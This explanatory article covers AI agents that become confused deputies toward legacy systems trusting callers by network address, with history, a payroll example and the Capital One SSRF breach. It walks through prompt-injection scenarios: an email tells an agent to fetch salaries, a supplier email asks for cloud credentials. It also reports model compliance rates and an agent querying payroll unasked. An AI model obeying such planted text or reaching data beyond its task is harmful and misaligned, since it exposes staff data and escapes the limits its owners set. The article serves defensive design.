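# AI agents and legacy systems that trust network location: how an agent breaks the boundary and how permissions can prevent it

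## What does it mean for a system to trust its callers by network location?

Location-based trust means accepting a request because of the network or address it comes from, without checking who sent it. An office web page that opens for anyone on the office network works this way, and so does a database that answers every machine in one range of addresses. Many systems that rely on location-based trust are legacy systems, which are old, still in use and hard to change.

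The practice matters again because organisations now run AI agents on the same networks. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. It may run inside the network but take instructions, or read text, from people outside it. A legacy system cannot distinguish the agent's requests from those of the staff it serves.

### The basic terms

Every machine on a network has an address, such as 10.20.4.7, and each packet of data it sends carries that address as its source. A private network uses addresses that the public internet does not route, so an outside machine cannot send packets directly to them. A firewall is a device or program that passes or blocks traffic according to rules, many of which concern addresses. An allowlist, which NIST describes under the older name *whitelist*, is a list of hosts, applications or other items that an organisation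 has approved. An address allowlist contains network addresses.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often as a condition of access. The definition includes processes, so a program can authenticate itself just as a person can. Authorization is the separate decision about what an authenticated caller may do. IEEE's explainer *Authentication* makes the same distinction.

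A system that trusts callers by network location accepts requests based on the address they come from, without checking who sent them. An address doesn't identify the person using a machine or the program that sent the request, and several machines can share one address. The alternative is per-caller authentication, which requires proof of which person or program is making each request.

### One request, two systems

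Suppose an engineer opens the company's code-review site, where staff read and approve changes to software, and the site relies on network location to decide which requests to trust. The engineer's laptop sends a request from 10.20.4.7. A firewall lets it through because its rule admits every address beginning with 10.20, and the site returns the page, with neither checking who sent the request.

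*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes how an engineer at Google reaches such a site when each caller must be authenticated. The request first goes to an access proxy, a program that stands between users and the application. The engineer's laptop presents its certificate, a cryptographic credential unique to that device. Because the proxy has not yet identified the user, it redirects the browser to a sign-on system, where the engineer supplies two forms of credential and receives a token. The proxy then has evidence of both the device's identity and the engineer's.

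The proxy then checks that the user belongs to the engineering group and has a sufficient trust level, and that the device is managed, in good standing, and has a sufficient trust level of its own. If any check fails, the proxy refuses the request. It runs the same checks on every request, whether the laptop is in a Google building or a coffee shop.

The two designs give different answers to the same callers:

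| Who sends the request | Site that trusts location | Site that authenticates each caller |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at an office desk | Accepts | Accepts |
| Engineer in a coffee shop, on a company laptop | Refuses | Accepts |
| Accountant at an office desk | Accepts | Refuses: wrong group |
| Visitor with a laptop on the office network | Accepts | Refuses: no device certificate |
| Hostile program on an office printer | Accepts | Refuses: no certificate or token |

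The site's owner means to let in engineers and their programs, and this set is the intended boundary. The network rule lets in anything that can send traffic from an address in the range. The two sets may overlap so closely that nobody notices the difference for years.

A site that trusts callers by network location without identifying them also cannot give them different rights, so an accountant can approve a code change if an engineer can. Its log is weak evidence too, because it records an address and an investigator must work out who was using it.

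### Common forms

The most familiar form is an internal web service with no login, such as a staff directory, a dashboard, or a control page for equipment. Often the service contains no access check and relies on the firewall to keep outside traffic away, so anyone who gets past the firewall can use the service in full. Remote staff usually get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that gives a distant computer access to the internal network. The VPN may authenticate them strictly, but the service still receives only an address.

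A database's own settings can limit connections to one address range, and some products let an administrator accept connections from that range without a password. The range may be too broad. The entry 10.20.0.0/16 covers all 65,536 addresses that begin with 10.20, even if the administrator only meant to admit four application servers. File servers have long had a similar feature, where a list of machine addresses determines who may open a shared folder and with what rights.

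The narrowest form is a service that accepts requests from any program on the same machine. Every computer has a loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1, for traffic that stays on the machine. Developers use it for local databases, debugging tools and helper programs, and they often leave out the login because no other computer can connect directly. But any program running on the machine can normally connect, whoever wrote it. Leaving out the login therefore relies on every program on the computer acting for its user.

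### From trusted hosts to zero trust

Some well-documented early examples are rlogin, rsh and rcp, the remote-login tools that came with Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. They let a user of one machine log in to another, run a command on it or copy files. Kantor (1991), in *BSD Rlogin*, attributes the wide use of rlogin partly to the convenience of skipping passwords, since administrators could configure many Unix machines not to ask for one when the connection came from a trusted host.

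The trusted hosts were listed in a text file, /etc/hosts.equiv, and each user could list more in a personal file called .rhosts. CFHT's *hosts.equiv*, a manual page on the website of the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope, describes the procedure. The software reads the system-wide file first, then the personal one, and applies the first matching entry. A line with only a machine's name admits each user of that machine to the account of the same name. A line with only a plus sign does the same for users of any machine. Kantor's description of the protocol shows that the user's name is a string of text that the calling machine sends when it connects. The server therefore relied on the calling machine to identify the user and on the network to identify the machine.

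Kantor repeated a warning from a textbook on Unix security that if several systems accept one another without passwords, an intruder who takes over one of them can get into all of them. The compromise he reports is to allow password-free login from a single workstation to the other systems, but never between those systems.

Two years earlier, Bellovin, in *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989), had made a more general case. He called reliance on the source address for authentication "extremely dangerous", since an attacker has many ways to forge one. The attack he took up first, which Robert Morris had described in 1985, runs as follows:

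1. To open a connection, a caller sends a first message and the server replies with a starting number, which the caller must acknowledge before sending data.
2. A forger writes a trusted machine's address on the first message. The server's reply goes to the trusted machine, so the forger never receives the number.
3. Berkeley's systems raised the number by a fixed amount every second and by half that amount for every new connection. The forger can therefore open an ordinary connection beforehand, read the current number and calculate the next.
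4. The forger acknowledges the calculated number and sends a command, which the server runs as if the trusted machine had sent it.

The official specification called for a much faster counter that advances about 250,000 times a second. Bellovin showed that this would not have prevented forgery. A forger who can time the round trip to within 10 milliseconds has 2,500 possible numbers to try. He estimated that, at five seconds a try, the forger would have a reasonable chance of succeeding within 7,500 seconds and would almost certainly succeed within a day.

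About fifteen years after his first paper, Bellovin recounted in *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* that Kevin Mitnick had reimplemented Morris's idea and used it to attack Tsutomu Shimomura. Bellovin also corrected the first paper's emphasis, writing that address-based authentication had been peculiar to Berkeley's software and that no official standard had endorsed it.

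He had allowed one exception in a 1989 footnote. There would seem to be little risk if the entire network, including the cables, is physically protected and all the operating systems are sufficiently secure. This is still the best argument for leaving an old system as it is, but it depends on every machine inside behaving as the owner expects. Making the numbers harder to guess hinders forgery, but it doesn't stop a request that comes from a genuine address on behalf of the wrong person.

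By 2014 Google was abandoning the idea of a privileged internal network. Ward and Beyer compare the usual corporate network to a medieval castle, where anyone who crosses the drawbridge can easily reach the rest. This model had worked well enough while all employees worked in the company's buildings, but mobile staff and cloud services had since made it hard to tell where the network's boundary was. Under its new design, BeyondCorp, Google assumed that its internal network was as dangerous as the public internet. It set out to move its applications behind the access proxy and to put office computers on an unprivileged network that connected them to the internet and a few basic services.

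*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207, sets out the same principle as guidance for US federal agencies, which other organisations may also use. It traces the idea to earlier work at the US Department of Defense and to the Jericho Forum, which argued in 2004 for limiting trust based on network location. It credits the name "zero trust" to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. Its statement that "network location alone does not imply trust" is directly relevant to legacy systems. A zero-trust policy may still consider location, for instance by refusing overseas addresses, but only alongside other factors such as the caller's identity and the condition of the device.

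Rose and colleagues compare the older practice of trusting callers by network location to airport security. Passengers go through one checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it counts as trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. In a network built on location-based trust, that zone may include the whole company. A checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have already passed it, so the zone should be small and the checkpoint close to what needs protection.

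### Why such systems survive

Some old systems cannot take part in a modern login. Rose and colleagues give the example of a legacy database with no programming interface for communicating with a gateway, a program in front of a system that authenticates callers and forwards only permitted requests. At Google, Ward and Beyer expected a "long tail" of work that would take time to move, including desktop applications that communicate with their servers in proprietary protocols. When they wrote, Google was still investigating the idea of pairing these applications with a separate authentication service. Bellovin had observed that flaws in a protocol are very hard to fix while staying compatible with equipment already in use.

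Replacement also takes a lot of work before it brings any benefit. According to Rose and colleagues, moving an existing workflow to zero trust will probably mean redesigning at least part of it, and an organisation first needs an inventory of its equipment, its users and the flows of data between them. If the inventory is incomplete and the policy engine lacks information about a legitimate caller, it will refuse that caller and the business process will stop. This is especially likely to happen with systems that a department set up without telling the IT staff.

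Ward and Beyer considered that moving every user and application to the new network at once would be "incredibly risky to business continuity", so Google installed a monitor on users' devices that recorded which traffic the new network would have blocked. A device became a candidate for the move when more than 99.9% of its traffic over 30 days would have passed. Above 99.99%, the monitor began to block the traffic that would not have passed, and the device had to work under that restriction for another 30 days before it was ready to move. Users who depended on an application that was not ready could ask for a temporary exemption.

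Few organisations can put that much effort into an old system that still does its job. In 2020, Rose and colleagues expected most enterprises to run zero-trust and perimeter-based arrangements side by side "for an indefinite period", though this was an expert judgement, not based on a count of systems. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practice guide with example designs that organisations may adopt voluntarily. Linux man-pages' *hosts.equiv* (2024) still explains the old mechanism, which lets users of a named host in without a password, but it doesn't show how many machines are configured that way.

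### Where an AI agent comes in

The language model in an AI agent produces only text, some of which requests the use of a tool, such as running a command, fetching a page or querying a database. The harness, the software around the model, carries out these tool calls and returns the results to the model, which uses them to determine the next step. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. None of this is visible to the legacy system, which receives a request from the address of whichever machine runs the tool and replies if that address is on its list of trusted addresses.

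An agent is a bridge agent if it can reach a system that trusts network location and people other than that system's intended users can influence the agent or receive its reports. A bridge agent can become what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Permission-level refusal means that the system that grants and enforces the agent's permissions denies it access, regardless of what the model outputs. "Bridge agent" and "permission-level refusal" are descriptive phrases, not standard terms in the security literature.

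## How does an agent carry a request across such a boundary?

An agent carries a request across the boundary by sending a new request from its own machine, whose address the legacy system accepts, and returning the reply to whoever asked.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a company keeps salaries and bank details on an old payroll server at 10.20.8.15. The server answers requests from any address in 10.20.0.0/16, the range that the 40 finance staff's computers use. Everyone else's computers use other ranges, and a firewall blocks their traffic to the server. The company then installs an AI agent at 10.20.6.30 and opens it to all 3,000 employees through a chat page. A warehouse supervisor, who has no right to payroll data, asks the agent what a colleague earns.

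1. The supervisor signs in to the chat page. The chat service checks her password, and this is the only point on the route where any program verifies who she is.
2. The chat service passes her question to the harness, which adds it to the model's input along with standing instructions, earlier messages and any documents the agent has fetched. If her name goes along, it goes as ordinary text.
3. The model produces a tool call to fetch the colleague's page from 10.20.8.15. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. The call has no field for the person who asked.
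4. The harness carries out the call from 10.20.6.30. The firewall compares that address with its rule and passes the traffic. Nothing in the request now refers to the supervisor.
5. The payroll server makes the same comparison and returns the salary.
6. The harness adds the salary to the model's input. On the server it was for finance staff only, but here it carries no such restriction.
7. The model writes an answer, and the chat service delivers it after checking that the session belongs to the supervisor.

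Every check succeeded, but none tested whether she was allowed to see the salary. The harness was well placed to check this because it handles both the conversation and the call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if no rule allows it.

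To demonstrate this in a mock payment system, he gave LangChain a fixed model output that called for a merchant's payouts to be redirected to an attacker's account. The toolkit's normal code made the change. Developers can add the missing check themselves, so the finding applies when they rely on the defaults.

The payroll server's log shows only the agent's address, so an investigator must search the agent's records for a conversation from the same time. If the company didn't keep those records, or if dozens of employees were using the agent at that moment, the search may fail.

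Newer services have a milder form of this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a service that demands a credential often receives the agent's identity but no evidence of what the person behind the request had authorised. An investigator can at least use the credential to identify the agent. A network address may not be enough to do this, because one machine can run several agents, possibly including some that nobody registered with the IT department.

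### The confused deputy

The pattern is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates it with what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL.

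Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could not block output to all other directories, because users had good reasons to send it there. It could not block output to SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output in it. A check for the name BILL would protect one file and leave the other sensitive ones exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. Similarly, nobody altered the payroll server, but it became unsafe when the company let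 a new kind of caller reach it.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who had started it, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", so that the compiler could try to open BILL on the user's authority and be refused. Some applications needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. Under that design, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to BILL cannot provide a capability for it.

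*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally, using a set R of permitted pairs. Each pair joins a source, such as a user or an agent, to a resource it may access. A confused deputy occurs when an authenticated user asks for a resource, R contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource), and the agent carries out the request anyway. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries.

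Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines a privilege as an operation on a resource, such as reading a salary record, and gives four conditions:

- the user lacks the privilege;
- the deputy has it;
- the user sends the deputy a request;
- the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence of that request.

The supervisor's question satisfies both definitions. Gallo's is broader because it doesn't require the deputy to have authenticated the user. Siu and colleagues assume that authentication and access control are already in place, and acknowledge that their framework is less useful without them. A payroll server that trusts network location has neither. The company may know who should see salaries, but the server stores no version of R to check.

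### Authority that comes with the address

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself if the person in front of it is deemed worthy. In the payroll example, the system accepts any request that comes from the right network location.

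Tymshare deliberately gave Hardy's compiler its licence and could revoke it. The payroll agent got access to payroll when somebody chose which machine to run it on, possibly without thinking about payroll, so there may be no record of anyone granting that access.

If the server required a credential, the company could give the agent one that covered only certain operations or expired after an hour. Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, which are credentials that a holder can restrict before passing them on, for example by adding a time limit or a single permitted recipient. Miller and colleagues show how to make access revocable. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a program called Carol, she gives him a forwarder that relays his messages to Carol, and she can turn the forwarder off later.

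Neither technique works with a server that requires no credentials. The agent presents nothing that the company could narrow or revoke, so on the server's side the company can only block the whole machine. Tymshare's "hats" would not help either, because the server has no list of employees and their rights, so it could not check a request made on the supervisor's authority.

Gallo proves a more general result about systems that pass authority from one program to another. No such system can have all three of these properties:

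- it decides whether to allow an action only from the authority the caller holds, whatever request led to the action;
- a program can hold authority of its own in addition to the authority that comes with a request;
- nobody can cause an action through another program that their own authority does not cover.

To prove this, suppose a program may perform an action on its own authority, but a requester may not cause that action. The requester's request leads the program to attempt the action. A system with the first property must decide as it would if the program were doing its own work, so it allows the action and violates the third property. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and is useful mainly because it makes the options explicit.

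Gallo would give up the first property by making each decision depend partly on the chain of requests behind it. The payroll server cannot do this because it receives no evidence of that chain and could not check any. The company can therefore either keep the agent away from the server or accept that outsiders can act through the agent. Gallo thinks it is generally impractical to strip services of their own authority, but keeping one agent away from one old server gives up much less.

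He also explains that a system can ignore the origin of a request and still work, because a network boundary may partly make up for the missing information. The payroll server relied on such a boundary until the agent arrived.

### Two conditions for an intact boundary

Whether an agent breaks the boundary depends on three sets of people. Let P be everyone the owner allows to use the legacy system, I everyone whose input can steer the agent, and O everyone who can see its output. For an agent that can reach the system, the boundary holds only if

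I ⊆ P and O ⊆ P.

The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the left set is also in the right set. The input condition, I ⊆ P, prevents outsiders from causing actions on the system, and the output condition, O ⊆ P, prevents them from receiving its data.

The conditions adapt two rules from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that labels data and restricts where it may go. As *SPA* (2026) explains, the confidentiality rule follows the Bell–LaPadula model and keeps sensitive data from unauthorised destinations. The integrity rule follows Biba's model and keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies both rules to agents and allows a label to be a set of users. The output condition closely resembles a policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that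 permits a tool call to send data out only if all recipients may read that data.

These systems check each tool call while the agent runs, whereas the company applies the two conditions to the whole agent before it starts. The conditions are stricter because they rule out any agent that can both reach payroll and read public web pages, even if it would never do both in one task. But they are simpler to apply, because the company only needs to know who can write to the agent and who can read from it. Checking individual actions may require knowing which piece of input led to each one, and Siu and colleagues describe that as an open problem in interpreting language models.

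An agent can carry a request across the boundary through its inputs alone or its outputs alone. Suppose only finance staff use the agent, but it also reads email from suppliers. A supplier's message could lead it to change an employee's bank details on the payroll server, even if the supplier never saw a reply. Now suppose the agent takes input only from finance staff but posts a weekly summary in a channel that the whole company reads. A finance officer who asks it to include overtime costs may unintentionally publish individual pay.

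I usually contains more people than the agent's list of users. It includes anyone who can edit a document the agent reads, send mail to an inbox it monitors, or write the description of a tool it uses. If the agent has a lasting memory, people whose text it stored months ago may also belong in I, because that text can affect later sessions. O includes the recipients of messages the agent sends and the readers of shared channels. Memory can add people to O as well. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that loads one customer's account balance and then mentions it to another customer.

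For the payroll server, P contains 40 people. The result depends on how the company sets up the agent:

| Setup | I: who can steer the agent | O: who can see its output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance staff only, no outside text | 40 finance staff | 40 finance staff | Both conditions hold |
| Finance staff only, weekly summary to all employees | 40 finance staff | 3,000 employees | Output condition fails |
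| Finance staff only, reads outside email but sends none | 40 finance staff and anyone who can email it | 40 finance staff | Input condition fails |
| All employees, no outside text | 3,000 employees | 3,000 employees | Both fail |
| All employees, reads and answers outside email | 3,000 employees and anyone who can email it | 3,000 employees and anyone it answers | Both fail |

The company in the example chose the fourth setup. Of its 3,000 employees, the 2,960 outside finance gained a path to the payroll server. The firewall rule and the server's settings did not change, and the agent's address was already within the permitted range. A review that only compared this year's network rules with last year's would find no change.

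These figures count the people with a path to the server. They don't measure how many would use it or how often the model would comply. A model may well refuse to look up a colleague's salary, but the boundary then depends on the model refusing every time, whereas before the agent was deployed the firewall blocked the supervisor's traffic whatever she asked for.

Under these conditions, the owner can still let employees get some information from the server, such as their own payslips. This is because, in Gallo's model, a person can have the right to cause an operation without having the right to perform it directly. In his example, a payment gateway moves a customer's money at the customer's request, although the customer has no access to the banking system.

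But this kind of arrangement needs a program that limits each person to the permitted operation. The payroll server cannot limit the supervisor to her own payslip, so unless a program in front of the server does, P can contain only people who may do everything the address allows.

### Three causes

The same improper request can reach the server for different reasons, and a defence against one cause may do nothing about the others.

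A supervisor may ask an agent in good faith for a salary she has no right to see, perhaps because she wants to know whether her pay is fair. She doesn't hide who she is or try to trick the agent, and she may assume that it would refuse if she weren't allowed to ask. The agent does what an authenticated user asked, so a scan for malicious instructions will find none. A check on whether the agent has strayed from its task will also pass, since looking up the salary is the task. To prevent this, some component between her and the data has to compare her rights with the data she asked for.

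In **prompt injection**, the instruction comes from someone other than the user, in material the agent reads on the user's behalf. Siu and colleagues define an indirect prompt injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. A recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F meets only the first condition. Both are met if an employee asks the agent to summarise an email and the email tells the agent to fetch salaries from the payroll server.

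Models vary widely in how often they follow such text. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The trials took place in a sandbox and counted attempts rather than successful attacks, and the two averages are reported without confidence intervals. The results still show that the company's choice of model makes a large difference, but the payroll server has no control over that choice.

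Sometimes an agent crosses the boundary on its own initiative, without anyone asking for the protected data. For example, a manager requests a draft staffing budget, and the agent finds no salary figures in the documents it has, so it tries the payroll server, which accepts the request. Siu and colleagues use the term "capability misuse" for a similar case, in which a user asks an agent for recipes and the agent queries the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. The user's request is legitimate and the agent has technical access to the records, but the task does not call for them.

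Whether this last cause makes the agent a confused deputy depends on the definition. The agent reads the salaries because of the manager's request, which satisfies Gallo's four conditions if the manager has no right to payroll. Later in the paper, he narrows the definition to cases where the request itself designates the target. This excludes the agent, because the manager never mentioned the payroll server. The narrower definition separates a deputy that someone has misdirected from one acting on its own initiative. The difference matters little to the server's owner, because the salaries may end up in the manager's draft either way.

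In all three cases the server receives a well-formed request from 10.20.6.30 and has no means of telling the causes apart.

### Chains of agents

Companies often use an orchestrator to split a task among specialised agents. One reason is safety, since an agent with few permissions can read untrusted material while another with more permissions takes the important actions. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out that if the agent with few permissions summarises the untrusted text and forwards it, an instruction in that text may still reach the agent with more permissions.

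Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. In one message, a stranger asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent but omits the fact that the user only authorised reading. The finance agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool makes the payment. The payment service has authenticated its caller correctly, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email led to the call. Each handover can lose information this way, because an orchestrator usually passes on a summary of the task, which may leave out who asked for it and what limits they set.

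One proposed remedy is to attach evidence to each handover. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that every agent's authority in a chain be cryptographically traceable to a permission given by a human. This would help a service that can check the evidence, but a server that trusts network location would ignore it and accept the final request based on its address alone, even if the chain's records were perfect.

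The formal work on chains of agents is also less complete. Siu and colleagues confine their framework to one agent acting for one user, and leave open how permissions should carry over when an agent delegates a task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) models systems of several agents, and identifies a variant of the confused deputy as one way they can exceed the permissions a task needs.

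The two conditions also extend to chains of agents. If one agent can send text to another, everyone who can steer the sender can potentially steer the receiver, so the receiver's I includes the sender's I. When the receiver returns its results to the sender, everyone who can see the sender's output may see those results.

Suppose the payroll company corrects its mistake by moving the staff agent to a network that cannot reach the payroll server and giving the finance department a separate agent that can. Only the 40 finance staff can sign in to the new agent, so both conditions appear to hold. Later, someone lets the staff agent send pay questions to the finance agent and receive the answers. The finance agent's list of callers grows only from 40 to 41, but I and O each grow from 40 people to 3,000.

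If the company then connects the staff agent to a supplier's agent, it may no longer be able to count the people in I. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, observe that an organisation can govern all the agents in a system only while they all belong to it. The payroll company can list its own employees, but it would have to rely on the supplier to say who can write to the supplier's agent and which other agents it takes input from.

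## Has this happened, with agents or with earlier software?

Earlier software has let outsiders through in this way. The clearest case is the 2019 theft of data on about 100 million people who had applied for credit cards from Capital One, a US bank. The evidence about AI agents is less direct. Researchers have found agent tools that accept requests without checking who sent them, but these flaws don't prove that anyone has used them to steal data.

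### Server-side request forgery

Many web applications fetch content for their users. For example, a chat site may show a preview of any link a user posts, which requires its server to request the linked page. If someone posts the address of an internal page, the server may request that too, and the preview will show them a page that the firewall would have blocked them from reaching. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attack in which an outsider gets a server to send a request that the outsider could not send directly.

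The word "forgery" is slightly misleading because the trusted server really does send the request. The source address is genuine, unlike in the attack Bellovin described. *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, a post on the Amazon Web Services (AWS) security blog, likewise explains that the requests come from the application itself, so they can reach internal resources that its owner never meant to open to outsiders.

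The chat site's server is a confused deputy. It also fails both boundary conditions, since outsiders can steer it and see what it returns.

How much an attacker can do with an SSRF flaw depends on the flaw. AWS distinguishes flaws that let an attacker choose only the address the server will visit from those that also let the attacker set headers, the labelled lines of extra information sent with a web request. An AI agent may offer more control than either. If its harness lets the model run commands, the agent can send any request that software on that machine can produce. However, the model may refuse to send a request that a web server with an SSRF flaw would forward automatically.

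### The Capital One breach

Capital One rented servers from AWS. Software on one of these servers can query the Instance Metadata Service at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from the server itself. The service returns information about the server, its network and its storage. If the customer has assigned the server a role, which is a set of permissions such as reading certain stored files, the service also returns temporary credentials for that role.

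According to AWS, this meant customers no longer had to write credentials into their programs or distribute them to servers by hand, and the temporary credentials changed frequently.

The first version of the service answered any request from its own machine. This is the narrowest form of location-based trust, since the trusted zone is a single computer. But a program on that computer may accept requests from the whole internet. At Capital One, that program was a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website before passing them on.

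The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) sets out the government's allegations against Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer:

1. Thompson scanned servers that AWS customers had rented, looking for web application firewalls whose misconfiguration let commands from outside reach the server and run there.
2. She sent commands to those servers and obtained security credentials for accounts or roles belonging to the customers.
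3. She used the credentials to list the customers' storage folders, which AWS calls buckets.
4. She copied data from the buckets that those accounts had permission to read to a server at her home.

According to the indictment, she ran one command to copy Capital One's data on 22 March 2019. It alleges that she took data from more than 30 organisations in all, including a state agency, a public research university and a telecommunications group outside the United States. She also allegedly used some of the servers to mine cryptocurrency.

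The indictment doesn't mention SSRF or the metadata service, but Krebs on Security (2019), a security news site, reported that the intruder used SSRF to make Capital One's firewall communicate with the metadata service. Amazon largely confirmed the technique in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted by SecureWorld, writing that after the intruder came through the misconfigured firewall, "we believe a Server-Side Request Forgery was used."

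The AWS metadata service checked only that Thompson's request came from its own machine, so it gave an outsider a genuine credential. The AWS storage service then accepted that credential. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Thompson implicitly represented that her commands came from users with permission to send them. An old system that stores passwords or access tokens could expose other systems in the same way, while a payroll server that returns only salaries would expose less.

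The role's permissions determined what the credential could be used to access. Krebs on Security reported that the firewall's role could list the files in any bucket and read each one. Stephen Schmidt, AWS's security chief, wrote that Capital One had set permissions "likely broader than intended", according to CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no ‘significant issues’ at other companies allegedly breached*.

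Amazon and its critics disagreed about how much the metadata service contributed. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes Schmidt as writing in his letter that "SSRF was not the primary factor". In The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, an Amazon spokesperson called SSRF one of many steps that followed the initial access and argued that the intruder could have used other methods.

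Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate Amazon, according to Wyden's office in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*. They argued that Amazon knew or should have known of the risk and that its competitors had dealt with it several years earlier.

Amazon was defending a product and the senators wanted an investigation, so both had reasons to assign blame as they did. But their accounts of the events are compatible. The firewall let the request in, the metadata service answered it, and the role's permissions gave access to the buckets. If Amazon is right about the other methods, a metadata service that identified its callers would have closed this route but might not have prevented the theft.

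A federal court convicted Thompson and sentenced her in 2022. Prosecutors appealed the sentence as too lenient, and the Ninth Circuit vacated it in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025). The trial judge then reimposed it, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*. The sentence is time served, five years of supervised release (three of them in home confinement), and 250 hours of community service. The judge also kept the original order to pay $40.7 million in restitution.

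Capital One's firewall forwarded outside commands because somebody had misconfigured it, so a review of its settings could have found the error. But the same kind of review may find nothing wrong with an agent, because an agent is meant to send requests for other people.

### What Amazon changed in the second version

AWS introduced a second version of the metadata service in 2019. Its announcement doesn't mention Capital One, but the weaknesses it addresses include misconfigured web application firewalls and SSRF. A program now has to obtain a session token before it can ask for anything else:

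1. The program sends the service a PUT request for a token. Web browsers normally fetch pages with a different type of request, called GET, and PUT is uncommon on ordinary websites.
2. The service returns a secret token, which is valid for up to six hours and only on the machine where the session began.
3. The program includes the token in a header of each later request for metadata or credentials.

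Requiring a PUT request blocks many simple forwarders. AWS examined third-party web application firewalls and known ways of misconfiguring them, and found that the "vast majority" do not pass PUT requests. An SSRF flaw that lets an attacker choose only an address also fails, because the attacker cannot change the request type.

AWS also says it decided against a fixed header because many SSRF flaws let attackers add any header they like, so an attacker who knew the value could supply it. A secret token forces the attacker to make one request, read the token in the reply and send it in a second request.

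Another check blocks requests forwarded by reverse proxies, which are servers that receive requests from outside and pass them to internal ones. A reverse proxy normally adds a header called X-Forwarded-For, containing the original caller's address, and the metadata service refuses a token to any request with this header. The check works only if the proxy adds the header, and many web application firewalls omit it because their makers want them to be invisible to the applications behind them.

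The hop limit is meant to keep machines that forward network traffic from passing on the session token. Every packet carries a number called its time to live. Each device that forwards the packet subtracts one, and the packet is discarded when the number reaches zero. The number typically starts at 64, but it starts at 1 by default for packets that carry the session token. A program on the same machine receives the token before anything is subtracted. If a machine misconfigured as a router or VPN server starts to forward the token to an outside computer, the number falls to zero and the packet is discarded.

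These checks stop several kinds of forwarding, but they have no effect on a program that can compose its own requests on the machine:

| How the request reaches the service | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| A firewall that forwards GET requests but not PUT | Answers | Issues no token |
| A reverse proxy that adds X-Forwarded-For | Answers | Refuses a token |
| An SSRF flaw that lets the attacker choose only the address | Answers | Issues no token |
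| A machine misconfigured as a router | Answers | Issues a token that cannot leave the machine |
| An SSRF flaw that gives full control of requests and shows the replies | Answers | Answers |
| An agent that can run commands on the machine | Answers | Answers |

Suppose the payroll company runs its agent on a server rented from AWS, and a supplier's email contains an instruction to report the server's credentials. If the model complies, the harness sends a PUT request, reads the token and uses it in a second request, and the service returns the credentials. The requests have no X-Forwarded-For header because they don't pass through a proxy, and the token stays on the machine, as the hop limit requires. The agent can then include the credentials in its reply to the supplier. The hop limit on the token doesn't affect this reply, which carries the credentials as ordinary text in new packets.

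The service doesn't identify which program is making the request. AWS presents this as a convenience because software can fetch its own token, so customers don't have to deliver one. An agent can fetch a token just as easily. Giving the agent narrower tools would help, because a tool that can only send plain GET requests would fail at the first step. But that protection would be lost if someone later added a tool that runs commands.

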